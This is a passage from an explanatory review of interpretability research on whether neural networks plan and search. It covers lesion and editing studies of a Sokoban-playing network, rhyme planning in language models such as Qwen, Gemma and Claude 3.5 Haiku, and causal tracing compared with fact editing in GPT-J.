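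The same study has evidence on graded difficulty, which comes from giving the network extra time instead of damaging it. Making the network wait six steps before its first move raised the proportion of levels it solved by 4.7%, and waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions. On the levels that waiting helped it solve, the network tended to push the first box too early when it didn't wait. This pattern is better evidence of planning than the link with solution length, because an early push can ruin a level even if the network is able to make every later move.

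Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did a lesion study on the same type of network. Each of its 96 *channels* is a grid of activations that correspond to the squares of the board. They classified 59 of these as *path channels*, which store where the player or the boxes will go. For each lesion, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recalculate its value from the current board. The network could still process the board but lost any plan that the channel had carried over.

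| Channels erased | Fall in the proportion of levels solved |
| --- | --- |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels picked at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing equal numbers of channels rules out that path channels matter more only because there are more of them. But the lesion removes memory, and most of the other channels hold short-term information that the network can recalculate. The small fall of 10.5% therefore doesn't show that the network could work without them. Some of these other channels pass on the next move, and editing those changed the player's action as intended about 99% of the time, compared with 86% for the channels that store the paths of boxes. Editing was therefore most effective in the channels that carry out the network's choice, as the motor does for the robot.

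The best evidence that the network compares paths comes from reading its connection weights. Short segments of a path start at the boxes and at the targets and grow towards each other. An obstacle produces a negative signal that travels back along a segment and erases it. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. To test this, the team cut the connections between the competing channels on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

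In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing several plans, because they could not find a value for each plan. By 2025 they were calling the network a mesa-optimizer. The competition between routes is good evidence for the later view, but the network compares routes in an unusual way. Although training penalised every step, the activations don't record how long a route is. Shorter routes usually win because their segments meet sooner. Whether this counts as comparing plans against a goal depends partly on the definition. Because the preference for short routes arises this way, there may be no part whose removal would abolish it and leave the rest of the planning intact.

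### Planning a word in advance

Language models produce text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time. A model that writes rhyming verse might choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it might choose it earlier and write towards it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write that word and also influences the words leading up to it.

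Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", but "a" is more common in English. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen then found the internal features that represented the planned word and set them to zero. The models became worse at choosing "an", but their choice of "a" hardly changed. If the test had contained only sentences that need "a", the same lesion would have suggested that these features did nothing. The result also fits the requirement that damage should be greater on tasks that need more planning.

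On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often represented a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. Given a line that ended in "grab it", Haiku planned to end the next line with "rabbit", and changing its internal representation of "rabbit" changed both the final word and the words before it.

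In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where in the text a model holds the rhyme. In the largest models they tested from three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a verse with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect on the rhyme, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed it. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Up to about layer 30, replacing its activations at the last word changed the rhyme. In later layers, replacing those at the line break had more effect, producing the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The 63% estimate comes from only five pairs of verses and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

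Ma and Rui also tried to find the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break:

| Heads whose output they replaced in Gemma-3-27B | Attempts that produced the new rhyme |
| --- | --- |
| Any single head | No measurable effect |
| The top two or three heads together | Almost none |
| The top five heads together | 46% |

The heads were ranked by how much attention each paid from the line break to the last word. Testing one head at a time would have missed all five important heads, just as it can miss important parts of a language model when the model compensates for their removal. The number of important heads may depend on which step the experiment examines. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that two heads account for most of the effect when a model adjusts the words leading up to a planned rhyme.

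All these studies look for a representation of one intended word. That word is a kind of goal, but finding its representation doesn't show that the model compared it with other possible endings. The evidence that language models plan ahead is therefore stronger than the evidence that they search.

### Finding a fact and changing a fact

The editing test assumes that if a part controls some behaviour, changing that part is a good way to change the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model.

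They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which is like covering the robot's camera and then restoring the route unit's signals. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the activations for "Paris" so the model no longer answered "France". They then restored the normal activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of "France" recovered. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. In a separate experiment, they changed the connection weights in one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

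Across 652 facts, editing a fact at the layers where tracing located it worked no better than editing it at other layers. At the layer where editors usually make the edit, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. Hase and colleagues' edits were almost completely successful in every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success and a second model. Even when they redesigned the edit to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

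Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, because where a fact normally travels is a different question from where best to change it.

This weakens the editing test as a way to locate a search. If editing a part redirects an agent, that part can influence the agent's plan, but the agent may normally make the plan elsewhere. To locate the search, the experimenter also needs to show that similar edits to other parts fail, but in the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, the edits worked in all three layers.

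Later work on Sokoban gives some support to the assumption that Hase and colleagues questioned, which is that locating a behaviour more accurately helps in editing it. Probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly instead, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the player's movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes. These edits changed temporary activations, whereas Hase and colleagues changed permanent weights, so the two results don't contradict each other.

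### One place or many?

To search, a network has to produce possible plans, work out their consequences and choose among them. If a signal passes through the network only once, different layers have to carry out these successive steps. In the chess network, the most important square changes from layer to layer, and the 78 heads that follow the moves of particular pieces are spread fairly evenly over all 15 layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that determines the rhyme changes around layer 30.

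The Sokoban network reuses its layers, so its planning is also spread over time. Its plan keeps improving while the player waits, and sometimes the player walks in a circle before touching a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. This suggests the network normally uses the circles to gain time for planning. Lesioning a channel throughout a level would not show when the channel matters.

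Whether the planning looks concentrated also depends on the choice of parts. The Sokoban network applies the same weights to every square of the board. If the parts are squares, a lesion to one should mainly disrupt routes through it, so the planning seems spread everywhere. But if the parts are sets of weights, a lesion to the set that extends paths should disrupt planning over the whole board.

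An edit supports this second description. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards then solved a 40-by-40 one. The edit let the network maintain longer plans of its own, whereas changing a stored plan redirects the agent once, so the edit is much better evidence that these weights do part of the planning. However, the result comes from only one board. The team also found the channels and weights by inspecting them, not through knockouts, and then used lesions and edits to check what they did.
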